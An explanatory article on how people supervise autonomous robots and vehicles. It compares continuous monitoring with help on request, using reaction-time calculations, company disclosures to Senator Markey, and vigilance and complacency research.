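# Human Supervision of Autonomous Robots and the Limits of Continuous Monitoring

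## What human supervision of a robot involves

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and acts on them as its program directs. According to Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report on armed robots, all robots have some degree of autonomy, meaning the ability to operate without human supervision. Robotaxis, delivery robots, drones and warehouse machines have a good deal of autonomy and steer themselves for most of the time they operate. Their supervisors are the people, often in another building, who watch them, advise them, approve their actions or take over. The operating company is the firm that runs the robots.

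Supervision ranges from direct control to monitoring machines that need very little help, according to *Attune* (2026), which presents a tool for studying how robot operators direct their attention. Many interventions are physical, such as walking over to clear an obstacle or keeping a bystander from getting hurt. Remote supervisors work through a screen. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) describes one such interface, from a simulator for exploration robots. It has a 3D map with the robot's planned path, feeds from the front and rear cameras, a panel of network and error messages, and controls for setting waypoints (places the robot must drive to) or shutting the robot down in an emergency.

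*CostNav* (2025), a benchmark for the economics of robot navigation, describes a pavement delivery robot that starts its day at a base near the area it serves. Orders come in from shops and delivery platforms. The robot drives to the shop, waits outside while staff load it, and then drives to the customer. Suppose that on the way it reaches a side street where a van has parked across the dropped kerb, the short ramp from pavement to road. The robot can wait, turn back and look for another ramp, or roll down a nearby driveway and pass the van on the traffic side, which is quicker but more dangerous.

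Some of the people who keep such a robot running are not formally its supervisors. *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026), a field study of delivery robots, describes operators who handled and monitored the machines on the street. Shop staff also loaded the robots, sorted out capacity problems and confirmed deliveries in a separate app. One of these staff, working alone at a counter, could not keep up. The study calls the result of all this work "staged autonomy".

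### Who notices, who decides, who moves

When a robot's usual route is blocked at the kerb, a person or a machine has to notice the obstruction, decide what to do, and move the robot. Most confusion about supervision comes from treating these three tasks as one. "A human is in charge" can mean that a person drives the robot, that a person could have stopped it, or only that a person will read about what it did afterwards.

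Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) made a similar division in a model to help engineers decide what to automate. They separated gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and proposed that designers choose which of these to automate and how far. "Noticing," as used here, covers the first two. They also warned that automating a function changes the person's work rather than simply removing it, and can give the person new coordination tasks.

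A robot's movement is controlled in layers that run at different speeds. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026), a survey of humanoid robots, describes one robot whose vision-and-language module runs 10 times a second while the module that generates its actions runs 120 times a second. Another robot controls its joints at kilohertz rates. Planning can tolerate network delays, so a remote person can tell a humanoid where to walk. That person cannot balance the robot, because a late correction may let it fall. A lost connection is less serious for a wheeled delivery robot, since it may only interrupt the robot's motion.

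Different answers to the three questions give five arrangements. The last column of the table is often the quickest way to tell which one a company is really using.

| Arrangement | Who notices | Who decides | Who moves the robot | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct control | Person | Person | Person | Nobody is driving |
| Human in the loop | Usually the robot's sensors and software | Person | Robot | The robot waits |
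| Human on the loop | Robot, with the person as a check | Robot, unless the person overrides it | Robot | The robot goes ahead |
| Remote assistance | Robot | Person advises, software applies the advice | Robot | The robot stays where it stopped |
| Review afterwards | Robot | Robot | Robot | The robot has already acted |

### Five ways past the same van

Under direct control, the supervisor sees the van in the camera feed, backs the robot up, steers it along the pavement to the next ramp and brakes for a pedestrian on the way. Doing this from a distance is remote driving. Many people call it teleoperation, but SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) avoids that word because the literature does not define it consistently. *Workers expect basic social skills but limited autonomy from future robots* contrasts a fully teleoperated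 robot, which needs a person throughout the task, with a delivery robot, which can take orders at intervals and work unwatched between them.

With a human in the loop, the robot cannot take a given action until a person commands or approves it. The robot's software detects the van, plans a detour via the road and halts. The supervisor looks at the proposed path on a map, checks the camera view for traffic, and approves or refuses. If the supervisor approves, the robot drives itself. An operating company may require approval before the robot enters a road but not while it drives along the pavement, so a human may be in the loop for only some of the robot's manoeuvres.

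In the debate over armed robots the phrase has a narrow meaning: Human Rights Watch applied it to robots that can select targets and deliver force only on a human command. Other writers use it much more loosely. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Human-in-the-Loop Control Paradigm for Construction Robotics*, use it for a two-armed façade robot that a person can steer through a virtual-reality headset, share control with, or leave to execute a task by itself. In the shared mode the command that reaches the arms is a weighted sum,

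u = α·u_h + β·u_r, with α + β = 1,

where u_h is the person's command, u_r is the robot's own, and the designers fix the weights in advance for each stage of the task. A priority list settles conflicts. An emergency stop beats everything. Limits on force and workspace come next and, in certain protected states, override even the operator's hand. The operator's override ranks below those limits, and the autonomous controller acts when no override is active. "Human in the loop" is a fair description of some of this and a poor one of the rest. Anyone who meets the phrase in a product description should ask which actions the robot is unable to take without a person.

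With a human on the loop, the robot acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. At the kerb, the software picks the detour and the robot starts down the driveway. The supervisor sees the planned path bend into the road, has perhaps a few seconds to spot a cyclist coming up behind the van, and presses stop or lets the robot carry on. If the supervisor is distracted, the robot behaves as it would with no supervisor, whereas a robot with a human in the loop would wait and deliver the lunch late.

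This arrangement therefore relies on continuous monitoring, in which a person watches a robot throughout its operation and the operating company expects them to notice when it goes wrong. The labels can obscure how much depends on this monitoring. Human Rights Watch (2013) pointed out that the US defence department's directive on autonomy in weapons includes "human-supervised" autonomous weapons, which match the on-the-loop idea, under its general term "autonomous weapon system". Under that classification, human supervision does not make a machine less autonomous.

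In remote assistance, a person helps the robot when needed but does not watch it continuously. SAE International defines it as the event-driven provision of information or advice by a distant person when a driverless vehicle meets a situation it cannot manage, so that the trip can continue. The delivery robot stops short of the van and sends a request. A supervisor who was busy with something else opens the request, looks at the images, and marks a route back to the next ramp. The robot then drives that route, still detecting pedestrians and braking for them itself. In one of SAE International's examples, a vehicle stops for an object that looks too large to drive over, and the remote assistant recognises an empty bag and instructs the vehicle to proceed. In an industry best-practice document, AVSC (2023) calls the conditions that lead to such requests "triggers".

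How much the person decides depends on the system. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes a robotaxi service in which the software may use or reject the person's advice. The person almost never notices the problem first. If the robot's software wrongly classifies the gap beside the van as clear, nothing triggers a request for help, and nobody is looking.

In the last arrangement, people only review what happened. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, says that "human off the loop", or "out of the loop", generally means the complete absence of humans from the process. The delivery robot takes whatever route around the van its software selects. The next morning, a supervisor finds a log entry for a late delivery, watches the clip, and perhaps forbids the driveway manoeuvre on that street. The review may prevent the next bad detour, but it comes too late to stop this one.

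### Advice, driving and a safe place to stop

Remote assistance and remote driving differ in who moves the machine, though both can involve a person at a desk watching a camera feed to get a robot moving again. SAE International counts any real-time performance of the driving task by a remote person as remote driving, including steering, braking and accelerating, and gives the remote driver authority to overrule the automation on the vehicle's motion. A remote assistant has no such role. The supervisor in our kerb example is assisting when they draw a line on a map, but driving remotely when they use a joystick to back the robot away from the van. When driving, the supervisor has to see everything that a driver would have to see.

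The British standards body's vocabulary (BSI, 2023) excludes driving, the fallback (what has to happen when the automation fails or leaves the conditions it was designed for), and any immediate safety-critical intervention from remote assistance. A remote assistant can get a stuck robot moving again but should not be relied on to prevent a collision in the next second.

The minimal risk condition is meant to cover that second. It is a stable, stopped state that a vehicle should reach when it cannot or should not continue its trip, to reduce the risk of a crash. Under SAE International's definition, the vehicle may stop in its own lane, pull out of traffic first, or return to base. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) calls the concept ambiguous. It was written for motor vehicles on roads, but the idea carries over well enough to pavement robots. A robot can wait for an answer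 at little risk to anyone if it is standing against a wall ten metres from the van, but not if it has halted in the road beside the van. Help on request therefore works only to the extent that the robot can reach a safe place to wait without help.

SAE International's examples also show one arrangement following another in a single incident. A delivery vehicle on a closed campus has a failure and parks itself at the side of the road, and a remote driver then takes it back to the yard. Direct human control begins only after the automation has stopped the vehicle safely, when there is time for it.

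### Sheridan's account of the supervisor's job

Stepping in when there is trouble is a small part of a supervisor's job. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave the classic description of the whole job, which he called supervisory control. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) defines the term in its strict sense as one or more people setting the starting conditions for a computer, adjusting it from time to time and receiving information from it, while the computer itself closes the control loop. Closing the loop means measuring the effect of one's own action and correcting for it, as the delivery robot does each time it drifts towards the edge of the pavement. The idea was modelled on a manager who gives general directions to staff, who then work out the details and report back in summary. Sheridan and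 Hennessy's simplest example is a lift operator who sees a passenger coming and presses the button that reopens the doors.

Sheridan divided the supervisor's work into a cycle of five tasks. Planning means deciding what the computer should do, such as which streets our robot may use, at what hours, and whether it may ever enter the road. Instructing means programming that plan into the machine. Monitoring means watching whether the automatic operation is satisfactory and making small adjustments. Intervening means interrupting the automatic control to switch tasks or deal with an emergency. Learning means using experience to plan better, for instance by noticing that the van is there every weekday at noon. Monitoring and adjusting follow each other at very short intervals, intervening leads back to new instructions over a longer period, and learning leads back to planning most slowly.

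A text from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) has a six-part version of the list that puts diagnosis between monitoring and intervening. The extra step is easy to overlook in a control room where someone has been watching all along, but harder to overlook when a supervisor who hasn't been watching opens a request and has to work out from a few images what a robot is doing in front of a van.

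Continuous monitoring covers one of Sheridan's five tasks, plus readiness to perform a second, intervening. The other three, planning, instructing and learning, can all happen while the robot is parked. A person can even intervene without having watched the robot beforehand. SAE International distinguishes monitoring from receptivity, the ability to turn one's attention reliably to a signal. For example, a person can notice a fire alarm or a ringing telephone without having monitored it. Remote assistance requires receptivity, while supervision on the loop requires monitoring, which makes the work considerably different for the person on shift.

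Sheridan and Hennessy's table of supervisory tasks lists monitoring as relevant in all four states a system can be in: starting and stopping, normal running, faults and maintenance. Yet they also describe the supervisor's behaviour as "intermittent more than continuous". Both can be true if the machine does part of the monitoring, which they thought necessary because a supervisor cannot be aware of every event in a complex system at once. A good system would therefore alert the person to conditions that may need attention, show only the information relevant to the decision, and suggest what to do. One person could then supervise many machines.

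An alert, however, can cover only conditions that the system can detect. The strongest reason to keep a person watching is that some failures produce no alert. For example, the robot may fail to detect a cyclist whom a person watching the same camera feed might notice. Watching helps in such cases only if the person still notices these things after hours in which nothing has happened, and has time to act.

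Some of a supervisor's tasks need unbroken attention, and others can wait for a signal. Direct control needs attention throughout, while approving a manoeuvre needs it only while the approval is pending. The hard case is noticing problems during the long stretches when the robot appears to be working normally.

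## Choosing between continuous watching and help on request

Whether a person must watch a robot all the time depends mainly on how fast its failures cause harm and whether its software detects them. A watcher cannot prevent harm that happens faster than a person can respond. If the robot can detect a problem and wait safely for help, continuous watching adds little benefit over having a supervisor respond to requests. Continuous monitoring is most useful for failures that the software misses and that develop slowly enough for a person to stop them.

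### Whether a person can act in time

A watcher prevents harm only if noticing the hazard, understanding it, deciding what to do and sending the command together take less time than the hazard allows. Consider a remote driver in charge of a car travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second. The picture takes time to reach the driver and the brake command takes time to get back, so the signal delay counts twice:

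distance before braking starts = speed × (2 × one-way delay + human reaction time)

Waymo gives a median one-way delay of 250 milliseconds for its remote assistants abroad and 150 milliseconds for those in the United States. These assistants do not drive the cars, but the figures give a realistic idea of the delay a remote driver would face. At 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), with an assumed human reaction time of 1.5 seconds, a car travels about 28 metres before braking if the round-trip delay is 0.5 seconds, and about 25 metres if it is 0.3 seconds. Firm braking, at an assumed 7 m/s², adds another 14 metres. The faster connection shortens the stopping distance by less than 3 metres, while reacting half a second sooner shortens it by about 7 metres.

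The human delay is therefore the larger one, at least for a single emergency stop. A slow connection affects steering more, because a remote driver makes a stream of small corrections, each based on an old picture.

A reaction time of 1.5 seconds also assumes that the driver was already looking at the right screen and understood the scene. Many published reaction times don't include the time needed to reach that understanding. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of research on drivers who take over from automation, defines takeover time as the interval between the request and the driver's first conscious input. *Take over!* (Lu, Happee and de Winter, 2020) reports that this interval can be as short as a second in urgent simulator tests. It contrasts this with an earlier experiment in which people watching video clips from a driver's viewpoint needed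 about 7 seconds to know how many cars surrounded them and where, and up to 20 seconds to know the cars' relative speeds as well. A vehicle moving at 50 km/h travels 97 metres in 7 seconds.

Lu and colleagues then tested whether danger improves this awareness. Their 32 participants watched clips lasting 1 to 20 seconds, some of which ended with a stationary car directly ahead. After each clip, they chose whether to brake, steer left, steer right or do nothing, and reconstructed the scene in a top-down view. The hazard made no major difference except in the one-second clips, where it worsened awareness, probably because the danger ahead kept people from checking the mirror. Awareness correlated only weakly to moderately with choosing the right action, so 7 seconds is not a strict minimum for a useful response. A person can correctly brake for a stopped car without knowing what is in the next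 lane, but swerving without that knowledge risks a collision.

These were students looking at a driver's view. Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (2021), in *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators*, argue that a remote operator's awareness differs significantly from a driver's and needs an interface that makes up for the operator's absence from the vehicle. The best measurements of how long people take to do something close to the real job come from Schrank, Walocha and colleagues (2024), in *Human-centered design and evaluation of a workplace for the remote assistance*. In their study, 34 people with the professional background that German law requires for the job sat at a desk with seven screens and assisted simulated automated shuttle buses. In one task, a bus had mistaken the reflections of buildings in a puddle for obstacles, and the participant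 had to recognise the error and clear the bus to continue. In the others, participants marked a path on a map or picked a different route.

On average, participants took 6 to 8 seconds to accept a request and another 29 to 54 seconds to resolve it, depending on the task and the difficulty of a memory exercise they did at the same time. The exercise did not significantly slow their acceptance of requests, but its harder version lowered their ratings of how well they understood the situation, and they took longer to resolve requests with it than with the easy version. Participants had practised all three tasks beforehand, so an unfamiliar problem might well take longer.

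A remote assistant takes about 35 to 60 seconds to respond to an alert, during which a car at 50 km/h would travel between 500 and 800 metres. Help on request therefore works only if the vehicle has already stopped or can carry on safely without an answer. Schrank and colleagues explain that German law requires the vehicle to bring itself to a safe halt first and does not allow the supervisor's help to be time-critical. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks in the United States, follows the same principle. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) told Senator Edward Markey that a truck's safety should not depend on anyone answering its request for help, and that a truck that got no answer would, for example, pull off the freeway.

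When a hazard appears 20 metres ahead of a car at town speed, a remote person can't respond in time even if they are already watching, so the car has to handle it alone. A pavement robot moving at an assumed 1.5 metres per second travels only 3 metres in the same two seconds, so someone watching it roll towards the road could plausibly stop it at the kerb.

### Whether the robot detects its own trouble

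Help on request cannot catch failures that produce no alert. California's records for 2019, summarised by Mutzenich and colleagues, give an idea of how such failures arise. Waymo's test cars drove 1.45 million miles and had 110 disengagements, in which a human operator took over from the automation. Of these, 61 concerned perception, including failures to detect an object correctly. The software has changed a great deal since then.

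Late detection is nearly as bad. Mutzenich and colleagues report that in the 2018 crash of an Uber test car in Arizona, the system took 6 seconds to recognise a pedestrian pushing a bicycle and determined that it had to brake hard only 1.3 seconds before the collision. If it had requested help at that moment, a remote driver's command would have arrived too late, so only someone who had spotted the pedestrian without being prompted could have helped.

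*Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (January 2026) reports an experiment that bears on whether watchers notice such things, though in a setting far from traffic. The 27 participants were staff and PhD students at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and at Monash University. The researchers classed 11 as novices, 11 as intermediate and 5 as experienced. Each person watched a simulated robot explore four tunnels and could step in once per tunnel by placing a waypoint. Until they stepped in, everyone saw the same recorded run, which had a failure built into it. The researchers later ran the simulation forward to measure how much of the tunnel the robot covered with each person's help.

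Novices stepped in earliest, usually when the robot stopped or came close to a wall. Intermediate and experienced participants waited longer, giving the robot a chance to free itself. Their help increased the area the robot covered, while the novices' help made no significant difference compared with leaving the robot alone. Yet among the 19 people who rated their confidence, novices gave themselves 7.0 out of 10, slightly more than the experienced participants (6.8) and far more than the intermediate ones (4.2).

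In one tunnel, the robot made a mistake that produced no alert. Near the end of the run it kept moving but turned into a long passage it had already explored, ignoring a shorter, unexplored one. Only a few participants noticed and corrected this, and the robot covered more ground by itself than with human help. People were poor at noticing a robot that moved smoothly in the wrong direction. They were good at noticing one that had stopped, but that is also the easiest failure for a machine to flag.

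A timer can catch a stall even when the robot's navigation software has not detected a problem. Bogg and Birrell, in *How a Visual Alert Reduced Unnecessary Human Intervention in an Automated Vehicle*, tested a display that counts how long a vehicle has stood still and alerts the supervisor after 10 seconds. An alert like this replaces part of the supervisor's monitoring, and the wait gives the vehicle time to move off by itself.

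When asked how help should begin, most participants in the tunnel experiment wanted the robot to request it. Expertise had no significant effect on this preference, although the researchers describe the preference as strongest among novices. The experiment was small, and its statistical tests appear to treat each person's four runs as if they came from four different people, which makes the differences between groups look more certain than they are. The runs were also short, and participants expected trouble. The results therefore support requests as a good way to start an intervention, but they provide little evidence of how people perform over a full shift.

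### How seven vehicle companies divide the work

On 3 February 2026 Senator Edward J. Markey wrote to seven American companies that operate self-driving vehicles, asking what their remote workers do, how often they step in, where they are based and how long signals take to reach them. His office set out the results in *Remote Back Seat Operators*. The table combines the roles the companies described in their letters with the delays they reported, some of which came in later correspondence.

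| Company | What the remote person does | Can that person drive the vehicle? | One-way signal delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Gives advice on request | No | 150 ms (US), 250 ms (abroad) |
| Aurora | Gives trucks advice on request | No | Not given |
| May Mobility | Suggests manoeuvres or approves the vehicle's proposals | No | 100–140 ms, at worst 500 ms |
| Motional | Approves the vehicle's plan or suggests another | No | 300 ms to the person, 80 ms back |
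| Nuro | Gives limited, structured input | No | 200 ms |
| Zoox | Monitors the fleet and gives guidance on request | No | At worst 333 ms |
| Tesla | Answers requests and can change the vehicle's path | Yes, as a last resort, up to 10 mph | Not given |

Help on request is the norm on the road. Waymo is the most explicit about this, telling Markey that its assistants are not "passively monitoring" vehicles to spot when to intervene. About 70 assistants are on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, too few for each car to have its own watcher. Zoox wrote to Markey that its remote staff monitor the fleet but are not "in the loop" until a vehicle sends a request. This seems to mean that they oversee the fleet as a whole, without a person watching each car.

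May Mobility's arrangement is closer to having a human in the loop for certain manoeuvres. Its staff suggest or approve driving choices that may take the vehicle outside its pre-approved behaviour. They have no access to steering, brakes or speed, and the vehicle can reject, adjust or delay their suggestions.

Only Tesla allows remote driving in service. According to its letter, its operators answer a queue of requests and can move a car a short distance forwards or backwards. If everything else has failed, they can take direct control of a car moving at no more than 2 mph and drive it at up to 10 mph, for instance to move it out of danger without waiting for someone to arrive on foot. The speed limit makes sense because a car at 10 mph (4.5 metres per second) travels 9 metres during two seconds of combined delay, instead of the 28 metres calculated above. Tesla's own signal delay is unknown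 because the company gave Markey no figure.

Waymo also has a tool that lets a specially trained agent prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 mph, at a fixed steering angle, to clear a lane on a fast road. Waymo said in February that nobody had used it outside training. The tool exists because stopping is not always safe. Mutzenich and colleagues point out that specialists disagree about whether stopping is appropriate when it leaves the vehicle in a line of traffic.

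Markey's office treats the variation in signal delay as a safety problem. It cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that no research or federal standard has identified a dangerous delay for remote assistance. When a stationary vehicle asks for advice, an extra tenth of a second matters little because a person needs about half a minute to work out an answer. The greater risk is that the scene changes during that time, so the vehicle has to check the advice against what its sensors detect when it acts. All seven companies say their vehicles do this. Markey's office doubts it, because a Waymo car passed a stopped school bus after a remote assistant gave it incorrect information.

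Several companies also said that their vehicles pull over if the connection fails. Markey's office reads this as an admission that the vehicles rely on remote help in dangerous situations. Pulling over could equally mean that the vehicles need help to finish the trip but not to stay safe, which is how remote assistance is supposed to work. The letters are not enough to tell which reading is right, because that depends on how reliably the vehicles reach a safe place by themselves.

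### What the companies would not disclose

None of the seven companies told Markey how often its remote workers step in. Waymo called the figures trade secrets that would reveal its engineering progress to competitors. It also argued that the raw number of requests is not material to judging its software, because the software resolves the vast majority before an agent answers. May Mobility wrote that its rate changes continually and that companies do not measure it in a standard way, so publishing it could mislead. Nuro cited security, privacy and proprietary information. Aurora said only that the frequency varies, and called its operational details commercially sensitive. Tesla skipped the question and ended its letter with a general appeal to trade secrets. Motional and Zoox gave no reason.

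Waymo has a point that raw counts of help requests can mislead. A car programmed to be cautious may send more requests than another car and still be safer, and a low rate can mean either that the software works well or that it fails to detect problems. But Markey had also asked what proportion of sessions led to human input that changed the vehicle's driving plan. Requests that the software resolves by itself would not inflate that figure, but no company supplied it.

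Motional disclosed that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by 2026. That suggests its cars have become better at getting around such obstacles. Without the total number of interactions, these percentages don't show whether people step in less often.

Markey has since asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator, to investigate, and says he is drafting legislation, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*. For now, the letters show outsiders what remote workers are allowed to do, but not how much the service depends on them.

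### Delivery robots, drones and home humanoids

Markey's inquiry covered only road vehicles, but the same reasoning applies to other machines. A delivery robot on a pavement is slow and can usually wait where it is, so help on request suits it for most of its trip. Road crossings are the exception, because a robot that stops halfway across is in danger, and one that misjudges a gap between cars may not request help. An operating company could reasonably have a person watch only the crossings.

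A drone cannot simply stop and wait for help, because hovering drains its battery and landing requires clear ground. If the request comes early, a remote person may have time to choose a landing place, but the drone still needs a way to land acceptably if nobody answers. Avoiding another aircraft or a cable at flying speed has to be automatic, like emergency braking in a car, because there is too little time to ask for help.

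A humanoid robot in a home moves slowly enough for a person to stop it before it puts a pan down on a child's toy, but it must keep its balance without human help. Continuous watching also intrudes on privacy in a way that it does not on a street, because the watcher sees into someone's home for as long as the robot is switched on. This favours help on request, with the camera opened only for a particular task and with the household's agreement.

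### Where one person per robot still makes sense

Watching only at crossings is one case of an idea that Nickerson and Skiena (2005) worked out for remotely operated vehicles in *Attention and Communication*. They marked parts of a route as special regions, such as roundabouts that a vehicle could not negotiate reliably. A person starts watching shortly before the vehicle enters a region, in order to understand the scene, then gives it full attention inside the region and otherwise leaves it alone. If the vehicle can pull over, it waits outside the region until the person is free. They also described lighter forms of attention, such as checking each robot periodically or glancing at a map of them all. The scheme depends on knowing in advance which places are dangerous, and an operating company learns this mostly from experience.

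One-to-one watching is most clearly justified during early testing, because nobody yet knows which failures the software misses and one purpose of the test is to collect the watcher's notes. According to Markey's office, Motional's vehicles still typically operate with a person on board. That person also has the full view from the car and avoids the signal delay of remote supervision.

Continuous watching also suits slow work where failure would be serious. If a robot arm fitting a panel above a busy pavement moves at 10 centimetres per second, it travels 20 centimetres during a two-second delay. The job lasts minutes rather than a whole shift, and stopping it causes little disruption.

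The usual objection to one-to-one watching is its cost. Nickerson and Skiena observe that a remotely controlled vehicle that needs its own operator has little if any financial advantage over one with a driver. That matters less if the robot's purpose is to keep a person out of a mine or a burning building. For other robots, a rough calculation shows when watching is worth the money. Suppose that an hour of watching costs $30, a serious accident costs $2 million, and a watcher would prevent half of the accidents that the robot would otherwise cause. Watching then pays for itself if the unwatched robot would have more than one serious accident in about 33,000 hours. For a fleet of 100 robots running day and night, that is one every two weeks. A prototype might well be that dangerous, but a company would have to withdraw a mature fleet with that accident rate, so on these figures watching a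 mature fleet would not pay for itself.

Of these assumed numbers, the share of failures a person catches (half) is the least certain. Someone who sees a test robot fail several times an hour is ready for the next failure, but may catch far fewer than half after months without a failure.

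## How well people watch machines that rarely fail

During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, watching their screens for blips from German U-boats. The longer they watched, the more blips they missed. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a research review written with tank crews in mind, notes that these observers were extensively trained and obviously motivated. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why they missed more blips as a patrol went on.

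### Mackworth's clock

Mackworth built a laboratory stand-in for the radar screen. A pointer moved round a blank dial in small jumps, about one a second. It made a double jump about a dozen times each half-hour, at irregular intervals. Participants watched for two hours, and their only task was to respond to the double jumps. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first 30 minutes, then more slowly for the rest of the session. Psychologists call this decline in detecting rare events over the course of a watch the vigilance decrement.

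Mackworth also looked for ways to prevent the decline in vigilance. Klein and Feltmate (2025) recount in *The vigilance decrement* that a telephone call during the watch, a half-hour break, or feedback on performance could reduce or even eliminate it. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, so an operating company that responds to a missed failure by telling its staff to concentrate harder is unlikely to improve their monitoring.

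Later experiments showed that the decline in vigilance is usually complete 20 to 35 minutes into a watch, with at least half of it in the first 15 minutes. In very demanding tasks, it can begin within the first few minutes. These figures are group averages, and Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* that individuals rarely follow the smooth average curve. Changing the watcher every half-hour therefore suits the average person but doesn't help someone whose mind wanders in the eighth minute.

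Some researchers doubt how far the laboratory result applies to real work. Peter Hancock, a human factors researcher, argues that experimenters create the decrement by imposing a dull watch on people who have no stake in it. One study supports him, finding that people reading mammograms did not get worse at detecting signs of cancer over time. But mammogram readers, besides having a stake in the work, must judge every image, whereas someone watching a robot's camera feed may have nothing to judge all day. Hemmerich and colleagues counter Hancock by citing declines in realistic studies of automated driving and in military surveillance. *Relationship of Event-Related Potentials to the Vigilance Decrement* reports that the decrement also occurs in nuclear plants, CCTV monitoring and baggage screening.

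### Why people miss what is on the screen

Someone watching a machine can miss a failure because they can't distinguish it from normal behaviour, because they see something odd but don't think it worth reporting, or because their attention has lapsed. Signal detection theory, a statistical account of decisions made on uncertain evidence, separates the first two causes. Sensitivity is how well a person tells signals from everything else, and the criterion is how much evidence they require before they respond.

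Psychologists have disagreed since 1963 about why people detect fewer signals as a watch goes on. Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found that people became more reluctant to report a signal, while Jane Mackworth and Martin Taylor found that people became less sensitive, meaning worse at telling signals from non-signals. The two are hard to separate, partly because most watchers raise very few false alarms to begin with. When they grow more cautious, their false alarms can hardly fall any further, so the drop in correct detections looks like a loss of sensitivity. In 2021 Jason McCarley and Yusuke Yamani used a method that avoids this problem and found evidence of lower sensitivity, greater caution and more lapses. Other researchers applied the method to a larger set of data and found evidence of lapses but not of lower sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate accept that a measured fall in sensitivity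 can be an artefact, but they do not think this rules out a real fall in some tasks. They want researchers to go back to studying which tasks produce one, using methods that avoid the artefact.

For robots, greater caution matters most, because it can be a reasonable response to a reliable machine. A watcher who wants to keep the total cost of errors down should intervene only if

P(what they see | failure) / P(what they see | normal running) > [(1 − p) / p] × (cost of a needless stop / cost of a missed failure),

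where p is the chance that a failure is happening at that moment. Suppose the watcher makes one judgement a minute and the robot fails once in 1,000 hours, so that p is 1 in 60,000. If a missed failure costs 1,000 times as much as a needless stop, the threshold is about 60. The scene has to be 60 times as likely under failure as under normal running before stopping the robot is worthwhile. For a robot that fails once in 10,000 hours, the threshold is about 600. A strange hesitation at the kerb that is 100 times as common in failing robots would justify stopping the first robot but not the second.

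People watching a screen seem to drift towards something like this calculation, though nobody actually works it out. Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of 30 studies which suggests that watchers overestimate how often signals occur at first, then report fewer until their reports roughly match the number of real signals. The formula also shows how an operating company can unintentionally make its watchers worse. If managers reprimand people for needless stops, watchers have more reason to avoid such stops, so they let more doubtful cases go.

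### One failure in 125 shifts

Suppose that once every 1,000 operating hours, on average, a delivery robot needs rescue from a problem its software doesn't detect, and that one person watches it in 8-hour shifts. That person would encounter an average of one failure every 125 shifts, or fewer than two a year, assuming 220 shifts a year. In Mackworth's experiment, double jumps occurred about 24 times an hour, or about 24,000 times as often as this robot's failures.

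No laboratory study can reproduce such a low failure rate, but the available evidence suggests that people miss more targets when targets are rarer. In a simulated baggage search that Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner published in 2005, people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when about one in a hundred did. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that people on long watches also detect rarer signals less often and more slowly.

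Now suppose that engineers make the robot ten times as reliable. The watcher meets one failure in 1,250 shifts, or about one in six years, and many people would leave the job without ever seeing one. If the watcher caught 80% of failures before the improvement and catches 40% after it (both figures are assumptions), the results over 10,000 hours of operation are:

| | One failure in 1,000 hours | One failure in 10,000 hours |
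|---|---|---|
| Failures | 10 | 1 |
| Expected number caught | 8 | 0.4 |
| Expected number missed | 2 | 0.6 |
| Cost of watching per failure caught, at $30 an hour | $37,500 | $750,000 |

The more reliable robot is still safer, since fewer failures get through even with a worse watcher. But an hour of watching now catches 95% fewer failures, mostly because there are fewer to catch and partly because the watcher catches a smaller share of them. A company that improves its robots and keeps the same watchers at the same screens may no longer have the same safeguard.

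### Fatigue or boredom

Researchers disagree about why attention fails. Overload theories hold that watching is hard work and uses up a limited mental capacity. In support, Hemmerich and colleagues cite experiments in which more demanding tasks produced steeper declines, and lack of sleep made matters worse. Underload theories hold that monotony bores people until they perform the task mindlessly or think about something else. Experiments support these theories too. People have done worse on an easy watching task than when they had two tasks, and have reported that their minds wandered more as a session went on.

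Researchers have proposed several newer theories to explain both sets of results. According to one, mental capacity stays constant but people gradually lose control over where they direct it. According to another, people unconsciously weigh keeping watch against more rewarding things they could be doing. In one recent study, performance declined markedly under low and high mental load but not under intermediate load, although this result does not always replicate. Klein and Feltmate doubt that any single explanation will prove right.

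The dispute matters in practice because exhausted watchers need rest and an easier display, while bored ones need more to do. A break helps in either case, so a company that can't tell which problem its staff have is safer giving breaks than adding work.

### Complacency when there is other work to do

Extra work can cause complacency, which in automation research means checking an automated system too rarely because it usually works. Unlike the vigilance decrement, complacency can occur when the person is wide awake but busy with something else.

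Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh measured how well people catch an automated system's failures in an experiment published in 1993. Over four half-hour sessions, participants did a simplified version of a pilot's work, keeping a moving target centred and managing fuel, while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and dealt with malfunctions. The system missed some malfunctions, which participants had to catch themselves. The share it caught stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and alternated between high and low every ten minutes for others.

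After about 20 minutes, the groups' performance differed. Participants with the alternating system caught about four-fifths of the malfunctions that the automation missed, while those with a constant system caught about a third. When the researchers removed the other tasks and left only the gauges, people caught nearly all the malfunctions, whether or not the automation's reliability varied.

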